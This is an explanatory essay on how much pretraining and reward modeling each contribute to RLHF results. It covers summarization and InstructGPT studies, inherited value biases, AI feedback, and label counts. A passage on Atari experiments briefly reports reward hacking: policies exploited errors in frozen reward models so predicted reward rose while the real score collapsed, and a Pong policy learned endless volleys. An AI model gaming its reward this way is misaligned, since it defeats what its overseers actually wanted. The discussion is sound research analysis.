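The checker also has to be capable enough. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to judge its own answers, which worked no better than prompting the same model to judge them. Training a 32-billion-parameter judge raised its accuracy by 10 percent. A small reward model was enough for Reddit summaries, so how capable a checker needs to be seems to depend on the task.

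Developers don't need a learned reward model for tasks where a program can check the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes such checks as a complement to RLHF, which remains necessary for tasks that depend on subjective judgment. Summarization is one of these tasks.

### Summarizing Reddit posts

Reddit users often end a long post with "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") and a short summary. Stiennon and colleagues selected 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on them as supervised baselines. They then collected comparisons between summaries, trained reward models, and used PPO to train policies with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

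People compared each model's summaries with the ones that the posts' authors had written. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model ten times as large. The reward model used to train the feedback model also had only 1.3 billion parameters, so the training did not depend on scores from a larger network.

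The feedback models' summaries also did better than the ones the supervised models had learned to imitate. One post came from a young man who had once had a girlfriend for three years but had never been on a date. His own summary misleadingly described a "First date after 3 years in a relationship". The larger supervised model left out that it was a first date. The larger feedback model correctly said he was going on his first ever date, and added that he would be cycling to the beach.

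The Reddit summaries were not a very high standard, because users don't usually write them with much care. But the improvement also appeared when people rated each summary separately. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model received an overall score of 7 out of 7 for 45 percent of its summaries, compared with 20 percent for the supervised model of the same size and 23 percent for the Reddit users' summaries.

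The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which could cover more of a post. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length accounted for about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback and supervised models. After adjusting for length, they found that people still preferred the feedback model's summaries to the original posters' about 65 percent of the time. Using the available space well is part of the task, but developers might have achieved the improvement due to length more easily by asking for longer summaries.

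The researchers also tested the models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. This was a considerable change of subject, since about two thirds of the Reddit posts were about relationships. The table shows average ratings for models with 6.7 billion parameters.

| Training after pretraining | Average length in characters | Quality, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None, with example summaries in the prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
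| Supervised, on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| Supervised and human feedback, on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised, on news articles | 300 | 5.40 |

The model trained with human feedback on Reddit summaries did almost as well on news as the model trained on news, although its summaries were much shorter. The model trained to imitate Reddit summaries did slightly worse than the pretrained model with a good prompt. Imitation therefore seems to have taught the model little that was useful for news, while feedback seems to have taught it something more general about good summaries.

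Length matters here too, since the feedback model's extra 48 characters could explain between a fifth and a half of its lead over the supervised Reddit model, based on the researchers' estimates of how ratings rose with length. Raters also gave 6.23, higher than any score in the table, to the first three sentences of each article copied word for word. They evidently valued coverage highly, so these ratings are a limited measure of summarizing skill.

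Stiennon and colleagues checked how often different measures matched people's judgments about which of two summaries was better. For summaries by the larger supervised model, the reward model of the same size matched those judgments about 70 percent of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with one another. The supervised model's own probabilities matched them only 54 percent of the time. For summaries by the larger feedback model, the figures were 62 and 47 percent. The reward model had started as a copy of the supervised model, so its higher agreement came from training on human comparisons. Pretraining and imitation may have supplied the knowledge needed to judge a summary, but the supervised model's probabilities were a poor measure of quality.

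The reward model was also sensitive to serious errors, scoring the original summary above a version with the people's roles swapped about 97 percent of the time. When people made small improvements to a summary, the reward model scored the improved version higher 83 percent of the time, and other people preferred it 84 percent of the time. When an improvement made the summary shorter, the reward model scored the better version higher only 63 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for people.

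Learning the reward from people also mattered. Using best-of-n to select for high ROUGE scores instead made quality peak sooner and at a much lower level.

### InstructGPT step by step

InstructGPT had to handle many tasks besides summarization, including brainstorming and classification. Ouyang and colleagues compared four stages of development: GPT-3, GPT-3 with a prompt containing examples, the SFT model, and InstructGPT. Each stage did better than the one before. The table shows how often contractors preferred InstructGPT to each of the others when every model had 175 billion parameters.

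| Compared with | What InstructGPT had in addition | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | All post-training | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt containing examples | All post-training, but not the prompt | 71% |
| SFT model | Reward model and reinforcement learning | 73% |

The comparison with the SFT model comes closest to isolating the reward model, because both models had learned from demonstrations.

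Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference rate of 85 percent corresponds to a gap of about 1.7 between two models' scores, and 73 percent to a gap of about 1.0. By this rough measure, the reward model and reinforcement learning account for somewhat more than half of the distance from GPT-3 to InstructGPT. The 71 percent figure would place prompted GPT-3 slightly above the SFT model, although contractors preferred the SFT model. The margins of error, 4 points for the 71 percent figure and 2 points for the 73 percent figure, are large enough to explain this inconsistency.

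More supervised training on existing datasets would probably not have closed the gap. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0, two public collections of language tasks. Both models did slightly worse than the SFT model, which was trained on far fewer examples. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model 79 percent of the time. FLAN and T0 consist largely of tasks whose answers are easy to score, such as classification, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas. These results do not show what a larger set of suitable demonstrations would have achieved, and neither OpenAI project tested a set of demonstrations that cost as much as its comparison data.

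InstructGPT's most famous result, that people preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the largest GPT-3, is weaker evidence for reward modeling because it combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The small model also learned from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which Ouyang and colleagues used for policies of every size, so some of its improvement may have come from the pretraining of a larger network. The 1.3-billion-parameter summarization model avoids both problems, since the researchers compared it with a supervised model and its reward model was no larger than the policy.

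Even the comparison with the SFT model is not perfectly controlled. PPO started from a different model, which had trained on the demonstrations for two passes instead of 16, with some pretraining text mixed in. This probably didn't matter much, because PPO's results did not seem very sensitive to the starting model. The reinforcement learning stage also included pretraining text, but this made little difference to contractors' preferences.

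The choice of prompts may have mattered more. The test prompts came from customers, but contractors wrote 89 percent of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning. Customers wrote 80 percent of the prompts for the reward model and all of those for reinforcement learning. InstructGPT was therefore trained on many more prompts like those in the test than the SFT model was. This may explain some of its advantage, and demonstrations for more customer prompts might have provided some of the same benefit.

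### Who judged the models

Many of the people who evaluated InstructGPT had also supplied its training data. The reward model could have learned their particular tastes, and they would then have preferred a model trained to satisfy those tastes.

Ouyang and colleagues therefore also hired contractors who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. These contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors. The criteria also changed somewhat between training and the main evaluation, with contractors putting helpfulness first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. But the new contractors came from the same hiring platforms, so their agreement doesn't show that users in general would have made the same choices.

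The test prompts could also have been unfair to GPT-3, because customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models. The researchers repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results were similar.

The comparisons favored the baselines in one respect, because the researchers had selected both the SFT model and GPT-3's prompt by reward score. Two of them spent an hour each trying prompts on GPT-3 and submitted their two best attempts, and the researchers used the one with the highest reward score. Both baselines had already benefited from the human comparisons used to train the reward model, so the 71 and 73 percent figures may understate its contribution. The effect was probably small, since choosing among a few candidates is a much weaker use of a reward model than training against it.

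### Which answers improved

The reward model's contribution also varied with the quality being measured. InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3, but that improvement came from the demonstrations. As Lambert pointed out in the same Interconnects post, the SFT model made things up less often than InstructGPT, and the reinforcement learning step increased the rate.

The pattern was reversed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues used automatic graders to count answers that were both true and informative. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, GPT-3 gave such answers 25 percent of the time, the SFT model 27 percent and InstructGPT 69 percent. The SFT model's answers were true 52 percent of the time, so many were true but uninformative. With a prompt that also told the models to decline to comment unless they were certain,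 the SFT model scored 21 percent and InstructGPT 32 percent. The gain from reinforcement learning against the reward model therefore depended heavily on the prompt, at 42 percentage points with the first and 11 with the second.

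## The case that the two contributions cannot be separated

A reward model for language is itself a pretrained network, so pretraining deserves part of the credit for whatever reward modeling achieved. Each stage also makes the other more useful. There may therefore be no correct way to divide the result between them, although the first two positions assume that the contributions are separate and can be compared.

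### Reward models are pretrained models

Stiennon and colleagues built their reward model in much the same way as InstructGPT's, from a fine-tuned language model with a new output layer. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, this layer has only a few thousand. Training on comparisons then adjusted the whole network. PPO also uses a value network, which estimates how well an unfinished summary will eventually score. This network started as a copy of the reward model. Every network in the reinforcement learning stage was therefore derived from a pretrained model.

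A reward model that started from random weights would have to learn English from the comparisons. The reward models of 2017 did start from random weights, but they scored behavior in simulated robot tasks and Atari games.

To measure how much the starting model mattered, Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, ranging from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, doubling the model's size improved accuracy about as much as tripling the comparisons. Across the whole range, the eightfold increase in comparisons would add about 3 points, and the 80-fold increase in model size about 11.

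The test shows that part of what looks like skill at reward modeling came from starting with a better pretrained model. But a larger network can also learn more from the comparisons themselves, so size doesn't measure pretraining alone. The rates also can't continue indefinitely, because the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was already approaching the accuracy of a single person.

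A much larger experiment found that the benefit of comparisons can depend on the model trained on them. For *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They used these pairs to train reward models from Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Six of their tests had objectively correct answers, in areas such as coding, mathematics and science. The smallest model didn't learn to generalize to any of the six. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two with more training pairs, but got worse on some of the harder ones. The largest improved on all six.

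On subjective tests, by contrast, more training pairs did not steadily improve any of the models at predicting which answers people or GPT-4 would like. Wang and colleagues suspect that style explains this, because their models relied less on an answer's length and formatting as training went on, while some of the judges still favored long answers.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from the mathematics board alone. It scored 83.3 percent on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, compared with 84.4 percent for the same model trained on pairs from all of Stack Exchange. Votes about mathematics can't have provided much information about safety or everyday conversation, which the test also covers. More likely, the model could already distinguish good answers from bad ones in general, and training on the votes adapted that ability to scoring.

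### Values inherited from the base model

If reward models get so much from pretraining, they might also inherit preferences that no human judge expressed. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by comparing reward models built on Meta's Llama language models with ones built on Google's Gemma models.

Their method relies on questions with one-word answers, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model can score every token in its vocabulary as an answer, so researchers can see its complete ranking without sampling. Some of the same researchers had earlier noticed a difference between two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variants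 of "Freedom".

To test whether this pattern was general, Christian and colleagues asked ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They used lists of words that psychologists had sorted into "agency" words, which concern individual goals (success, skills, freedom), and "communion" words, which concern relationships (love, friends, family). The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower, when the question was about the best thing, and these differences reversed when it was about the worst.

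The differences were moderate. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so they also favored love and friendship, but by less.

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the underlying language models. They compared the probabilities that a small Llama and a small Gemma gave to 82 of the nouns as answers, and found the same split in both the assistant versions and the base versions, which had not had any post-training.

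They also treated the difference between the two language models as if it were a reward. In theory, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty raises an answer's probability in proportion to e raised to a multiple of its reward. Working backward, the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities gives the reward that would turn one model into the other. The raw ratio is misleading for tokens that neither model would ever use, so they weighted it:

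score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. Suppose a nonsense token has a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama. The logarithms differ by 13.8, but the weighted score is less than 0.00001. For a word that rises from 10 percent to 50 percent, the logarithms differ by only 1.6, but the score is 0.48.

For the "greatest thing ever" question, the highest-scoring token of more than 85,000 was "Freedom". The lowest was a formatting mark, and the next lowest was "Love". The researchers repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of seven Llama and three Gemma assistants, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time. The gap generally grew with model size.

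Finally, they trained their own reward models to see how long the difference would last. They started from a 3-billion-parameter Llama assistant and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma assistant, and used identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference was largest at the start, shrank during the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. They also trained on other amounts of data, from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. More data left a smaller difference, and it took about 100,000 comparisons to mostly remove it.

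That did not work for every model. A reward model built on Qwen favored communion words even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the Llama-based model after about 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models from other developers, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed clearly after more than 630,000. However, they were trained with a method designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its preferences.

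These results show that a set of comparisons does not by itself determine a reward model. Two developers could buy identical human judgments, follow identical procedures and end up rewarding different answers. But the experiments cover only one-word answers to unusual questions, and Christian and colleagues did not train policies against the reward models to see whether the differences would affect an assistant's behavior. They also used a training method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters, and full training might have erased more of the differences. About 100,000 comparisons mostly closed the gap between Llama and Gemma, which also counts against the idea that the contributions cannot be separated, since the human data eventually overrode most of what the base models had brought.

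In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model's test score was not enough to predict how well it would work in RLHF. Results could be much worse if the reward model and the policy came from different lines of models. A developer therefore can't pick the best reward model without knowing which pretrained model it will be used to train.

### When models supply the judgments

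Developers can also have a language model make the comparisons, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles. A model uses them to criticize and revise its own answers, and later to judge which of two answers is less harmful. In the original experiments, people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

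*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) extended the approach to Reddit summaries. In one post, the writer had bought a gaming computer without telling their mother. The RLHF summary included her rule that the writer needed permission to spend more than 2,000 kroner, which the summary from supervised fine-tuning left out. Policies trained on AI judgments also picked up key details that the supervised model missed, although their summaries were sometimes less coherent than the RLHF ones. According to a review in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), people had no statistically significant preference between the two methods for summaries or helpful dialogue, but they rated the AI-feedback version higher for harmlessness. The review also describes a criticism that many of the gains may come from using a judge much stronger than the model being trained.

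*Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) proposes that pretraining gives a model knowledge of human values that it mostly doesn't use when generating text. Most text has little to do with right and wrong, so learning to predict it does little to make the model favor harmless answers. When the model judges responses by a principle such as "choose the less harmful response", it uses that knowledge. This would explain how a model can improve by learning from its own judgments, since they draw on knowledge that its answers mostly did not.

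Young illustrates this with arrows of length 1 in two dimensions. True safety is (1, 0), so an arrow's first coordinate measures how far it points toward safety. The model's habits of generation are (0.1, 0.995), and a good set of principles is (0.95, 0.31). Training on the judgments adds these two arrows, giving (1.05, 1.305), or about (0.63, 0.78) when scaled back to length 1. The first coordinate therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.63. With bad principles at (−0.8, 0.6), it would instead fall to −0.40, and the model would point away from safety.

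The theory fits an earlier finding by other researchers that base models already contain an internal direction associated with refusing requests. But Young ran no experiments, and the theory depends heavily on the assumption that a model represents safety as a single direction. If the theory is right, pretraining supplied most of the content of the judgments, and the comparisons made the model act on it.

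*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the more radical claim that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward model. In its derivation, the reward for a complete answer is essentially the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, a score extracted this way was right 70.2 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for the best of four reward models trained on preferences.

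This seems to conflict with Stiennon and colleagues' finding that their supervised model's probabilities were a poor guide to people's judgments. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues extracted the score from an assistant that had already been through post-training, which may have changed its probabilities to match people's preferences. Their other experiment avoids this problem because they trained a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using rewards extracted from the same model. Its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 33.0 to 38.8 percent without any human comparisons.

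There is also evidence that training a separate output layer is worthwhile. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compares rewards derived from a language model's probabilities with scores from a new layer like the one Stiennon and colleagues added. Even with the same starting model, data and loss function, the probability-based rewards generalized worse to new kinds of text, because they relied more on the particular tokens in an answer. On RewardBench 2, where the task is to find the one good answer among four, the best trained reward model had only 8 billion parameters and scored 84.1 percent. It beat two much more capable general-purpose models used as prompted judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5 percent) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5 percent).

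Newer reward models often generate written reasons for their judgments. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, which generates its own principles and a critique of each answer, and can combine several attempts by voting. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes other systems that follow written principles, which a developer can change without retraining, or that extract rules from preference data and check answers against them. Research on reward models now commonly uses model judges too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies the effect of using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, all labeled by an existing 70-billion-parameter reward model.

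People still influence the result, but earlier in the process and less visibly. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that the principles in Constitutional AI are specific enough to encode some of their designers' preferences. The AI judge may also have learned from human comparisons. Lambert noted in *How RLHF works, part 2* (Interconnects, 2024) that GPT-4 or a similar model had supplied the judgments in most popular open preference datasets. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with RLHF, so models trained on those datasets were learning indirectly from OpenAI's contractors. Much pretraining text also consists of people praising, correcting and arguing with one another, and it is hard to decide whether a preference learned in this way should count as pretraining or as human feedback.

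### The elicitation view

In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (Interconnects, 2025), Lambert proposes that post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviors already in the base model. This elicitation view gives both pretraining and post-training a large role.

Nathan Lambert compares a base model to the chassis and engine of a Formula 1 car. Teams start each season with a new car and spend months improving its aerodynamics and other systems. The best teams gain more during a season than they do from one chassis to the next, but the chassis still limits how fast the car can become. Lambert cites two versions of OLMoE Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The second version averaged 48 on the developers' tests, up from 35, with most of the pretraining unchanged.

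On the elicitation view, the useful behaviors mostly originate in pretraining, but most of the recent gains users noticed came from post-training. Lambert calls pretraining arguably the most important part of the process, and expects larger base models to benefit from a wider range of later changes. But he rejects the word "superficial". In his opinion, LIMA was right that a small number of examples can change a model substantially, but it gave readers the wrong idea of how much post-training could achieve. He also accepts that post-training can teach new skills, though he thinks drawing out existing ones is usually much more efficient.

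Meta's Llama 3 announcement, quoted in Lambert's *How RLHF works, part 2*, gives an example of what elicitation could mean for preference training. When the model struggled with a reasoning question, it sometimes still produced the right reasoning. Meta's researchers concluded that the model could find the right answer but not select it, and that training on preference rankings taught it to select. The model would have kept producing the correct reasoning only sometimes without the rankings, but they could not have helped if pretraining had not given it correct reasoning to select.

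One weakness of the elicitation view is that it is hard to prove wrong. Lambert admits that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and suggests it is often safer to assume the model encountered it in pretraining. Under that assumption, almost any improvement can count as elicitation. The view also describes how the stages work together without measuring how much each contributes.

The boundary between the stages has also blurred. Lambert counts everything after the bulk of pretraining as post-training, including a late phase of training on high-quality web text, which others might count as pretraining. Pretrained models can also learn from text that earlier assistants wrote. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes an Olmo base model whose responses contained phrases about checking its work 97 percent of the time when they opened with "Okay",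 compared with 5 percent when they opened with "To". The "Okay" opening also moved the model's internal state closer to the states produced by synthetic reasoning examples in its training data. If other models learned that style through reinforcement learning and then wrote the examples, the behavior originated in their post-training, even though it looks like a product of this model's pretraining.

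### Why the credit depends on the order

A simple example shows why it can be impossible to divide the credit even with perfect measurements. The numbers in this table are invented scores for an assistant's quality, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | No reward modeling | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0 | 5 |
| Pretraining | 40 | 70 |

Suppose pretraining alone raises quality from 0 to 40, and adding reward modeling raises it to 70. Counted in that order, pretraining gets 40 points of credit and reward modeling gets 30. If we add reward modeling first, it gets only 5 points, and pretraining gets the other 65. Pretraining's share of the total is 57 percent in the first case and 93 percent in the second, even though the final assistant is the same.

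Measured separately, the two contributions add up to 45 points, and the remaining 25 appear only when both are present. One solution is to average each contribution over the two orders in which they can be added, which gives pretraining 52.5 points and reward modeling 17.5. Economists call this the Shapley value, and it has the advantage of treating both contributors by the same rule. But it gives each of them half of the 25 shared points, and no experiment could show that half is the correct amount.

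Developers always pretrain first, which is a good reason to use 40 and 30 when describing what happened at each step. But that order doesn't show that reward modeling produced its 30 points independently, since the same step would have produced only 5 without pretraining.

It isn't clear how to fill in the table for real systems. For "reward modeling without pretraining", researchers could train a policy from random weights against an ordinary reward model, but that reward model would still have learned English through pretraining. Removing pretraining completely would mean starting both networks from random weights, and the reward model would then have to learn English, as well as what people prefer, from the human comparisons.

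The example also suggests an objection to the whole third position, which is that few people need to divide the credit for a finished assistant. A developer with a base model wants to know what another month of work or another batch of comparisons would add, and that question can be answered. In the invented example, adding reward modeling to the pretrained model adds 30 points, however we divide credit for the 70.

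Better comparison data improved one model more than a different algorithm or a larger reward model did. Lambert's *RLHF roundup* (Interconnects, 2024) describes a series of changes to a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. Training it with DPO on an older set of Anthropic's human comparisons raised its average test score by 1.3 points. Switching to UltraFeedback, a newer synthetic dataset, added 2.9 points, and replacing DPO with PPO added another 1.2. Using a much larger reward model, with 70 billion parameters, produced no reliable further gain.

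Even these measurements are specific to a particular base model. When Lambert's team first tried PPO on other base models, they had less success than with Llama 2. A developer can measure the value of the next step without dividing the credit between pretraining and reward modeling, but may have to measure it again when the base model changes.

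## Human label counts, from control tasks to language models

If pretraining contributes most to the results of RLHF, training that starts from a pretrained model should need fewer human judgments than training that starts from nothing. The 2017 control-task networks started with random weights, while the language projects that followed started from pretrained models. Their label counts are easy to find but hard to interpret, because almost everything else also changed between them.

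### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues began with an untrained policy, which moved a simulated robot or played an Atari game more or less at random. Their reward model, which they called a reward predictor, was also untrained. Three processes then ran side by side:

- The policy practiced in the simulator, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to do whatever the reward predictor currently scored highly.
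- A program cut clips of one to two seconds from this practice and showed them to a person in pairs. The person chose the clip "in which better things happen", called a tie, or answered that they couldn't tell.
- The reward predictor trained on the judgments collected so far.

The predictor gave a reward to each moment of a clip and added these up. The totals for the two clips went into the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers adjusted the formula to assume that people answered at random 10 percent of the time, since people make some mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

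The researchers trained three predictors, each on a different random sample of the judgments, and averaged their scores. To choose which clips to show, the program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the predictors disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

This setup used no pretraining. For the robot tasks, each predictor had just two layers of 64 units. The researchers also removed clues about the goal. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen and kept the robot simulations running after the robot fell over, because ending them would have given the policy a clue that falling mattered.

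On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons per task brought performance close to that of reinforcement learning on the true reward. The researchers also replaced the people with a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as these simulated labels to equally efficient, except on one task, where they did better. The contractors on that task had instructions to favor a four-legged robot that stood upright, which was more useful guidance than the official reward's bonus for standing.

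Seven Atari games were harder, and the researchers used 5,500 human labels for each. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 simulated labels were enough to match or nearly match training with the true reward. On Breakout and Space Invaders, the policies improved substantially but never matched it. With human labels, the policy for Q\*bert never beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human labels worked better than the true score. A policy that explores at random seldom passes another car, but the contractors rewarded any progress toward passing one.

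The researchers also taught behaviors that had no reward function. They used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. Teaching another robot to move forward on one leg took 800 comparisons, and teaching the Enduro car to stay level with other cars instead of passing them took about 1,300.

The timing of the labels mattered as well as their number. When the researchers collected all the labels at the start, the policy later reached situations that the predictor had not learned to score. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same volley endlessly. When labels arrived throughout training, people could see such behavior and rate it lower.

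### A head start from demonstrations

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) gave the policy a better start by training it to imitate an expert player before training it with comparisons. InstructGPT later followed the same order. They tested nine games, using about 1,100 to 6,800 labels per game. Most labels came from a program with access to the game score, but people supplied them in some runs.

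About 1,000 comparisons were enough for the policies to beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games. In Pong and Enduro, the policies outperformed human players, which even perfect imitation could not have achieved.

Demonstrations also reduced the number of comparisons needed. In Q\*bert, a policy with demonstrations and 1,100 labels outperformed one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require a lot of exploration, comparisons alone achieved nothing, presumably because a policy acting at random hardly ever did anything worth preferring. Across the experiments, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

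This is good evidence that a better starting point can replace human labels, since the games and the method stayed the same. But these demonstrations were specific to each game, and in Enduro, where the expert played rather poorly, they hurt performance. Pretrained image-processing layers, which are closer to what pretraining provides for language, brought no significant improvement.

Ibarz and colleagues also froze reward models from successful runs and trained new policies against them. This never helped significantly, and in three games it did much worse than collecting labels during training. The policies exploited errors in the reward models, so the predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed. This overoptimization happened even though the frozen models had been trained on the full set of labels.

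### Style and summaries with GPT-2

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes experiments with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on two kinds of task, which took very different numbers of labels.

In the style tasks, GPT-2 continued a passage from a book. Labelers picked the most positive of four continuations or, in another version, the most vividly descriptive. The researchers trained on 5,000 of these choices for each style. People preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88 percent of the time for positive writing and 86 percent for descriptive writing. Using 20,000 choices brought no clear gain. Collecting labels throughout training didn't help either, unlike in the Atari tasks.

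To explain why so few labels were enough, the paper cites earlier work in which models trained only to predict text learned to classify sentiment from very few labeled examples. If GPT-2 could already tell cheerful writing from gloomy, the labels mainly had to indicate which one people wanted. They didn't have to teach the model to write coherently, because a KL penalty kept its output close to the original model's.

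For summaries, the researchers collected 60,000 choices, and the resulting model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. It did so 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles, though it usually skipped greetings and other preamble. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of the Reddit posts, but they slightly preferred the post's first three sentences to the model's summaries.

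Copying had an advantage because a copied sentence usually stays true. When the researchers checked summaries of 30 Reddit posts, 26 of the copying model's were accurate, compared with 8 from a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. But the labelers may also have favored copying because it made their job easier. They had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and they could check accuracy quickly by looking for copied sentences. Labelers chose the same Reddit summary as the researchers 46 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time.

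More labels of this kind would probably have reinforced the same habit. Stiennon and colleagues got much better summaries the next year from a similar number of labels (64,832). They gave labelers detailed training and regular feedback, and collected comparisons in large batches. They also started from larger models that they had already fine-tuned on human-written summaries, so better labels were probably only part of the reason.

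### Label counts since 2017

Later projects collected far more labels. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its open chat models, reports more than 1.4 million human comparisons. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues assembled 40 million preference pairs, which they believed to be the largest curated dataset of its kind at the time. They trained reward models on 26 million of those pairs, with machines supplying or checking most of the labels.

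The table separates human labels from machine labels. The last two rows are general-purpose reward models, and the others are policies.

| Year | Task or system | Starting model | Human labels | Machine labels | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Simulated robots | Random weights | 700 per task | Only as a check | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
| 2017 | Atari games | Random weights | 5,500 per game | Only as a check | Matched the true reward in some games |
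| 2017 | Backflip | Random weights | 900 | None | Repeated backflips |
| 2018 | Atari games | Policy trained on demonstrations | 3,400 or 6,800 per game, in some runs | 1,100 to 6,800 per game, in most runs | Beat imitation in seven of nine games |
| 2019 | Story style | GPT-2 | 5,000 choices among four | None | Positive or descriptive writing |
| 2019 | Summaries | GPT-2 | 60,000 choices among four | None | Mostly copying |
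| 2020 | Reddit summaries | GPT-3-style models after SFT | 64,832 | None | Summaries people preferred to the posters' own |
| 2022 | InstructGPT | GPT-3 after SFT | 33,000 rankings of four to nine answers | None | Following many kinds of instructions |
| 2022 | Anthropic's RLHF assistant | Language models with up to 52 billion parameters | About 162,000 | None | Helpful and harmless conversation |
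| 2022 | Constitutional AI | Language models with up to 52 billion parameters | 135,296, on helpfulness | 182,831, on harmlessness | Declining harmful requests with an explanation |
| 2023 | Llama 2 chat models | Llama 2, up to 70 billion parameters | 1,418,091 | None in Meta's own set | Helpful and safe conversation |
| 2025 | WorldPM | Qwen2.5, up to 72 billion parameters | About 15 million pairs, from votes | None | Scoring answers |
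| 2025 | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Qwen3 and Llama 3, up to 8 billion parameters | A verified part of the first 1 million pairs | Most of 26 million | Scoring answers |

The rows don't all use the same unit. Each of InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings contains 6 to 36 pairs, for a total of between 198,000 and 1.2 million pairs. That total could be close to Llama 2's.

Some totals also leave labels out. Anthropic first trained the reward models for its 2022 assistant on data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, as *Decoding Alignment* (2025) points out, and the total of 162,000 comparisons doesn't include that data. *Llama 2* lists 176,625 comparisons for Stiennon and colleagues' project instead of 64,832, probably because the larger figure includes comparisons made for evaluation.

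### Why the counts rose

Human label counts mostly rose after pretraining arrived, but the tasks also became far broader, so the counts alone neither show that pretraining replaced labels nor give strong evidence that it didn't.

All 700 labels for a robot task concerned a single goal, which the researchers could describe in a sentence or two. InstructGPT's rankings covered many kinds of request. The reward model typically had only one ranking for each request, and it had to score responses to requests that were not in its training data. A network trained from random weights almost certainly could not have learned to do this from 33,000 rankings.

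The number of labels used can vary widely between tasks even when the starting point is the same. Christiano and colleagues started from random weights for both an Atari game and a robot task, but used about eight times as many labels for the game. With GPT-2, summarization took 12 times as many labels as the style tasks, and the summaries still went wrong. Differences this large could easily hide a reduction in labels due to pretraining.

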